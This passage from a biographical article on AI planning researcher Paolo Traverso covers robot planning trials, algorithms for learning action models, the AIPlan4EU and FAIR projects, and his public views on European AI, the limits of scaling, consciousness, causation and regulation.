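| Navigation failure | 3 of 4 | 35.83 | 453 s |
| Perception failure | 3 of 4 | 32.73 | 425 s |

Utility is higher when the robot delivers valuable objects early. The box had no value of its own, but UPOM selected it because it let the robot carry several objects at once. The team had also added a retry count so that RAE could repeat a failed method, much as a strong cyclic plan would, before discarding it. When the robot failed three times to reach a table, RAE sent it to another and later back to the first, where it collected objects. In the trial with the arm failure, a cable snagged and triggered the emergency stop. An operator freed the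 cable while RAE kept retrying.

The robot delivered 19 of the 24 objects. It never detected at least four of the five it missed, and RAE cannot plan for undetected objects. Lima and colleagues left that problem for later work. Their trials show that the system runs on real hardware and recovers from some failures. However, they did not compare it with another system, and the 49 seconds saved by using the box are based on one run with it and one without.

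### Learning an action model from experience

Traverso's work on learning has mostly been with Serafini and Leonardo Lamanna, whose doctoral thesis at the University of Brescia lists Traverso as co-advisor. *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues, 2021) presents OLAM, an algorithm that learns an action model by experiment. OLAM starts with the names of the actions, the objects and a vocabulary for describing states, but no information about what any action requires or changes. It observes the whole state without error, and each action has one predictable outcome.

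OLAM begins by treating every fact it can express about an action's objects as a precondition, then discards those that prove unnecessary. If a robot opens a door in the dark, for example, OLAM removes light from the preconditions. If the robot next fails to open a locked door with its gripper full, OLAM records that the action needs an unlocked door, an empty gripper or both. To find out whether the gripper must be empty, OLAM uses an ordinary planner to get the robot to an unlocked door with its gripper full. If the door opens, the gripper was irrelevant and the lock was the obstacle. OLAM learns the action's effects by comparing the states before and after each success.

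Lamanna and colleagues proved that OLAM always stops and that, from the state in which it stops, the learned model allows all the plans that work in reality and no others. So if a complete planner finds no plan from that state, none exists. For other starting states, OLAM returns a model whose plans always work but which may miss some plans that would also work.

The researchers tested OLAM on 23 standard domains. In 14 of them it learned the model from a single small problem, and it never needed more than five. It found all the true preconditions in every domain and all the effects in every domain but one, which violated one of the method's assumptions. Its usual mistake was to keep an unnecessary precondition that had been true in every state it could reach. Random exploration gave much worse models. In a direct comparison on 13 domains, OLAM was faster in every domain than FAMA, a method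 that learns from recorded executions, and at least as accurate. Unlike OLAM, FAMA can also learn from incomplete observations.

Lamanna and colleagues (2025), in *Lifted action models learning from partial traces*, removed that restriction. Their method, called OffLAM in the software library AMLGym, learns from recorded sequences of actions in which only some facts are visible before and after each step. It fills in missing facts with logical rules, then infers preconditions and effects. For instance, an action in the standard planning language can change only facts about the objects it names, so if a robot opens one door, any other door stays as it was. The researchers proved that the learned models have properties other methods did not guarantee. OffLAM outperformed a leading earlier method on many standard domains, and its models were much more effective for solving planning problems.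 Unlike OLAM, it cannot choose an experiment to resolve an uncertainty.

Hector Geffner praised the 2025 textbook on its website as "an original and ambitious work of synthesis", but his group in Aachen disputes how far those guarantees go. In *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025) wrote that OffLAM has no guarantees when the recordings may also omit some of the objects involved in an action. Their example is moving a package between two trucks, which must be in the same place. The place doesn't change, so if the recordings never list it as part of the action, OffLAM can't learn the condition. The two positions may be compatible, since what OffLAM learns can be correct even if it misses a condition of this kind.

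The Aachen group has shown that some action models can be learned from even less information. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025) described SIFT, which needs no observations of states. For example, if a robot always drops a parcel before picking it up again, SIFT can infer a hidden fact that alternates between true and false, which a person would call "holding". The paper proved SIFT sound and complete, but the recordings it learns from must name every object an action involves. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions and States* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) relaxed this requirement and worked out which facts must be visible instead. All these methods learn from recordings supplied to them, whereas OLAM plans in order to learn. This idea is also a theme of FAIR, Italy's national AI programme.

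OLAM still needs a person to supply its vocabulary. *Online Learning of Object-Centric Symbolic Models in Partially Observable Environments* (Lamanna, Serafini and Traverso, 2026) describes an agent that also learns the vocabulary and how its observations relate to each object's state. The agent outperformed reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and needed significantly less training.

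### The cost of operational models

The main objection to RAE and UPOM is that people have to write the methods by hand. An expert needed about three person-months for a prototype that helps computer networks recover from attacks. Patra and colleagues expected later projects to go much faster because they had since added features that weren't available to the expert. On Mobipick, the team also had to give every low-level routine a simulated counterpart and a way to detect success, and experts had to estimate its costs and probabilities.

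In return, engineers maintain one model instead of two, and UPOM ranks the methods for them. They can also need few methods, as the five simulated settings had between 6 and 17 each. But the methods cover only the situations the engineers foresaw, and if none suits the current one, UPOM can find only that they all fail.

Learning has so far removed little of this work. The neural networks trained with UPOM help RAE choose between methods but don't create any. OLAM, OffLAM and the Aachen algorithms produce action models, from which a robot could learn that a door must be unlocked, but not how to turn the handle. These models might still save effort, because UPOM has to predict the outcome of every command, and Patra and colleagues suggested learned models as a fast way to do that. OLAM's models would first have to predict several possible outcomes with probabilities, as UPOM requires, instead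 of just one. For the methods themselves, the researchers could only suggest approaches to investigate, such as program synthesis and learning from a tutor's demonstrations.

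## Strategic roles, integrative AI and public statements about AI

Since January 2021 Traverso has been Director of Strategic Planning at FBK while continuing his research. He coordinates research and development in the areas FBK considers most important. According to his CV at FBK, he brings together researchers, companies and public institutions, fits local projects into national and European programmes, and looks for trends in AI research where FBK could take a lead. He also has to plan how projects can support themselves after their first grant runs out, a problem that all the large projects he has led since 2021 have faced.

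FBK has used other titles for the post. An older profile on FBK's magazine site calls him Director of Strategic Marketing and Business Development, and FBK Magazine's *Paolo Traverso intervista Nello Cristianini* (2023) gives the same title in Italian. The provincial press office called him director of strategy and development in May 2023. His CV uses the present title for the whole period since 2021, so these titles appear to refer to the same job.

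### AIPlan4EU and its planning library

From 2021 to 2023 Traverso coordinated AIPlan4EU, a European Union project to make automated planning usable outside planning research. Many planning programs already existed, but a company with a delivery problem could hardly tell which one suited it, because they accept different kinds of problem. Each program also has its own installation and instructions.

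The project built Unified Planning, an open-source library for the programming language Python. Micheli, Bit-Monnot and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Unified Planning* with a warehouse where robots carry boxes to a packing point. The user describes the robots, the actions and the goal in Python. The library identifies the features this description uses, such as numbers or durations, and checks which installed planners support them. If the user first treats a robot's move as instantaneous and later specifies that it takes 40 seconds, the library looks for a planner that can handle durations, and the user doesn't have to learn another planner's language. The library can also rewrite some problems to remove a feature that few planners support.

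The project also designed software "bridges" between the library and industrial technologies. By mid-2022, the project had issued four of its five planned open calls, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* in CORDIS, the EU's research database. It used some of these calls to recruit outside organisations with planning problems to solve.

The library is still in use. In *New release v1.3.0*, Valentini (2025) announced a new version on 17 December 2025, two years after the project ended. The release fixes bugs and adds support for changes that continue without further action, such as a tank that keeps filling after a robot opens a valve. In June 2026, *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) used this version to plan production on a model of the Festo MPS 500, a modular factory line for teaching and research. The model had nine kinds of action and 45 objects, and the work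 involved no physical machines. This is good evidence that researchers use the library, but a simulated teaching line is little evidence of adoption by European industry, which was the project's larger aim.

Users of Unified Planning also have to model their problem themselves. The factory study reduced this work by generating the planning model from standard digital descriptions of the equipment, but someone still had to write those descriptions.

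### FAIR and the meaning of integrative AI

FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research) is Italy's national AI research programme. The Ministry of Universities and Research funded it with €114.5 million from the PNRR, Italy's plan for spending European recovery money. FBK Magazine's *AI for the future of Italy* (2025) counts 350 researchers and 25 public and private partners, coordinated by the National Research Council (CNR). FBK coordinated Spoke 2, the FAIR research section on integrative AI, and Traverso led it from December 2022 to December 2025.

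He also sat on FAIR's scientific and technical committee, which he now chairs, according to his current FBK profile. Marco Conti of the CNR was chair in November 2023, so Traverso took over after that.

Integrative AI combines techniques that researchers usually study separately. At FAIR's conference in Rome on 10 December 2025, Traverso explained it using a project from Trentino as an example. The provincial government had asked whether AI could help build better services for citizens, and one of the problems was how to make tourism more sustainable for visitors and residents. The resulting tool uses machine learning to predict tourist flows, then a "what-if analysis" to help the operator decide how to respond. For example, it could recommend increasing parking capacity.

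If 1,200 cars are forecast for an August Saturday in a valley with 900 parking spaces, the operator can tell from the forecast alone that 300 cars will have nowhere to go. A what-if model can compare responses, such as opening a field for 300 cars or running a bus that replaces 200 of them. A good integrative system would also have to account for how the forecast and the responses affect each other, because an extra car park may attract more drivers and make the original forecast too low.

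Traverso had described integrative AI more ambitiously in a March 2023 essay in FBK Magazine, *The European (and Italian) road to a new artificial intelligence*. He wrote that it would learn from both data and models and fuse them, which called for "a new theory" across many disciplines. In his view, the smartest system understands when to hand control to a person, either because something unforeseen has happened or because it would be wrong for a machine to decide. The tourism tool, which feeds a forecast into a what-if analysis, is useful and fits the simpler definition he gave in Rome, but it does not by itself amount to a new theory.

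The tool came out of AIxPA, a project on AI for public administration with a separate budget of €5 million. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *AIxPA* dates the project from June 2023 to December 2025, while Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Progetto AIxPA* has it ending in October. The province's departments designed and tested the uses, FBK directed the science and technology, FAIR contributed expertise, and companies were to produce and maintain the software. According to FBK Magazine, AIxPA was among the winners of a prize for AI in public administration. FBK Magazine's *AIxPA* (2025) reported that the project's team presented results in Trentino in November 2025.

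Apart from this tool, the clearest result in Traverso's field that FBK Magazine attributes to FAIR is work on "planning to learn", the idea behind OLAM. FBK's account of the conference has no figures on how accurate the tourism forecasts were, how many operators use the tool or whether it eased congestion. Traverso said the tool could be extended to the whole country.

The recovery funding was temporary, and participants at the conference discussed what would follow it. According to FBK, the FAIR Foundation continues as a national infrastructure for AI research. FBK's account gives no budget for the next phase, so it is unclear whether research continues on the same scale.

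### Fellowships and advisory posts

Traverso's other appointments include two honours and two advisory roles:

- EurAI, the European association for AI, made him a fellow in 2005 "for pioneering work" in the field and service to its community.
- The Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association (AAIA) made him a fellow in October 2022.
- He has sat on the scientific advisory board of DFKI, the German AI research centre, since January 2019, with a term that runs to December 2028. The board meets twice a year to audit the progress and results of state-funded projects.
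- He was an expert member of the 2020 Covid-19 task force, which worked for Italy's innovation ministry.

He is also on the scientific committee of a data centre inside a working mine in the Val di Non, north of Trento.

### Fears of AI and a European "third way"

Since 2019 Traverso has often spoken about AI to the general public and to doctors, lawyers and businesspeople. Most records of these talks come from FBK, which sometimes quotes him and sometimes only summarises what he said.

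On 16 November 2019 he gave a TEDxTrento talk whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence, the reality and the dream, overcoming fears". In *Intelligenza artificiale, la realtà e il sogno, superando le paure*, Sciascia (2019) introduces the talk with the old worry that technology will take over, and writes that robots are machines and that people must set social and ethical limits for them, partly through technology itself. Sciascia does not quote Traverso directly, so the wording may not be Traverso's.

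FBK Magazine's *La terza via dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2019) quotes Traverso from a forum in Paris a few weeks earlier. He described an American model of AI driven by business and a Chinese one with a strong government role, conceived largely for social control. He said Europe wanted an ethical, transparent and inclusive model. He also argued that a different kind of AI needs different technology, which can explain its reasons and produce results that people can verify. A patient, for example, should be able to learn why a system predicted a certain illness. He wanted final decisions left to human reasoning.

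He repeated the idea at the Wired Next Fest in Rovereto on 6 May 2023, describing a "third way" that takes account of regulation and society rather than aiming only at more powerful neural networks (Provincia autonoma di Trento, *Wired Next Fest Trentino*, 2023). He called ChatGPT's answers appealing but listed problems including its unreliability, its social and gender bias, the computing power it needs and a reliance on statistics that treats minorities as if they did not exist.

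The third way is a programme for research and policy, and its success depends on whether systems built to these standards can compete. Traverso's best evidence is a field trial he described in an interview for Start Magazine's *L'era delle macchine pensanti* (2025). The province paid FBK to find out whether AI could save irrigation water in apple orchards and vineyards, and it saved up to 70% under certain conditions. The trial shows that a specialised system can be very useful, but not that such systems outperform large general models, because he reported no comparison with one.

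### Is there an upper limit to scaling?

On 24 May 2024 Traverso joined a panel on the strategies of big technology companies at Trento's Festival of Economics. FBK Magazine's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2024) reports that he called the race towards ever larger systems unsustainable in both investment and energy, and said it had "an upper limit that cannot be exceeded". He saw this as an opening for smaller companies and public research, which could build simpler systems that do one job reliably.

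His claim concerns what the world can pay for and supply with energy. He did not say on that occasion that larger models will stop getting better.

Spending must have some limit. In the same issue of Start Magazine, Marco Dell'Aguzzo put the 2025 infrastructure spending of the largest American technology companies at almost $400 billion. If that sum doubled every year, it would pass $100 trillion after eight years, close to the present output of the world economy. The magazine also reported that most AI systems were unprofitable. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, was spending about $1 billion a month and expected revenue of $500 million for the year.

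The same figures show that the limit was not close in 2024. Companies then spent far more, and OpenAI announced a plan to invest $100 billion a year for four years. Investors who disagree with Traverso expect AI to raise productivity across the economy and eventually repay these sums. He gave neither a figure nor a date, so no single year of growth can refute him. For the same reason, his claim does little to help predict when the race will slow.

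A limit on spending also would not stop AI models from improving. If better methods halve the computing needed for a task, the same budget covers twice as many such tasks. The leading models of late 2026 can do much that those of May 2024 could not, including long software tasks and research-level mathematics. Traverso told Start Magazine in 2025 that AI was advancing faster than any earlier industrial or digital technology. His case for small models is stronger where cost, energy use or control over data matters more than a wide range of abilities.

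### Consciousness and pilot projects

On 4 October 2025 Traverso took part in a public debate in Trento on whether machines can be conscious. "Intelligence is different from consciousness," he said, according to FBK Magazine's *IA e coscienza* (2025). He defined AI as functions that allow a computer to calculate, not to understand, and accepted that it can outperform people at specific tasks. He thought the worst mistake would be to believe a machine is conscious when it is not.

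Given this distinction, a machine's skill at conversation does not show that it has an inner life, though people often infer one. Whether a machine could have both remains open, and settling it would take a theory of consciousness. The article also mentions a joint memorandum by several speakers that treats consciousness as specific to human beings. This is FBK's description of the memorandum, and it is a stronger claim than those in the sentences the article quotes from Traverso.

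At the FAIR conference that December, he said that "Italy is full of pilot projects" and criticized a reluctance to go beyond experiments. He wanted a shorter path from research to use, in which public bodies identify needs and companies develop products to meet them. He gave AIxPA as an example of this systemic approach and mentioned work with the civil protection service on assessing damage from fires, floods and earthquakes.

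However, AIxPA was also a trial with a fixed end date. Its division of labour addresses the problem he described by making companies responsible for maintenance, but its success depends on whether administrations still use and pay for its tools some years from now.

### Correlation, causes and trust

Traverso gave a keynote on trust in AI at the EBN Congress, a meeting of European business and innovation centres held in Trentino on 17–19 June 2026. FBK Magazine's *Human-Centric AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Neural networks learn correlations, not causation." According to FBK's summary, a system that doesn't understand causes cannot be completely reliable. Traverso concluded that people should understand AI's limits and build systems that improve human decisions without replacing the people who make them.

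The tourism project illustrates why the difference matters. In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 famous villages and 20 of 100 obscure ones have a large car park. Hotels are 90% full in the famous villages and 30% full in the obscure ones, whether or not there is a car park. Average occupancy is then 78% in villages with a large car park and 42% in the others. A neural network trained only on car parks and occupancy would learn this pattern and predict well. But if an obscure village built a car park because of this pattern, its hotels would stay 30% full.

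The claim is true here, but the problem is in the data, and a simple table of averages would mislead the village in the same way. If the records also showed which villages were famous, a network could compare villages of similar fame and find that car parks make no difference. If the province built car parks in villages chosen at random, the network could learn their true effect even without data on fame, because famous villages would be about equally common among those with and without new car parks.

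Many neural networks now learn partly from the results of their own actions. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 train by trial and error on tasks such as programming, where a model changes some code, runs it and gets the result. This is closer to an experiment than to passive observation. Language models are also trained on many explanations of causes, so they can often answer causal questions correctly, though a model may repeat an explanation without being able to apply it to an unfamiliar case. "Correlations, not causation" is therefore a fair warning about much of machine learning but too broad as a general law.

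An AI system does not always have to identify causes for people to trust it. One of Traverso's examples is a system that examines retinal images for risks linked to diabetes. It misses a small number of cases, but it can screen many people who have no regular access to the test. Doctors can judge it by its errors on new patients, even if it has learned only correlations. They should check it again when the cameras or the patients change, because a pattern found in one hospital may not hold in another.

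At the October 2025 debate, Traverso said FBK was working towards systems that find their own data, detect when they have learned enough and identify causes. OLAM already does some of this on a small scale in experiments.

### Regulation and catastrophic risk

In FBK Magazine's *AI Act* (2024), Traverso said the European Union's AI law encourages a move "from quantity to quality". He said the United States and China had invested billions in extremely powerful systems, and he thought Europe could compete only with more reliable ones, built on correct and transparent data. He wanted lawyers and specialists in each field to help build them. He welcomed the law's general direction but did not assess particular rules.

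On 26 November 2023, Italian and foreign scientists called for binding rules on large generative models in *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. The FAIR Foundation, Serafini and Roveri signed it, but Traverso's name is not on the list. Neither the foundation's signature nor the absence of his name shows what he thought of the letter.

None of Traverso's quoted statements deals with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, or with the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. His 2019 talk touched on the fear of machines taking over, but this is known only from Sciascia's summary. In June 2023 he recorded a 35-minute conversation with Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at the University of Bath, partly about the risks of AI and its legal regulation. FBK Magazine lists the topics but does not report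 either man's views on them.
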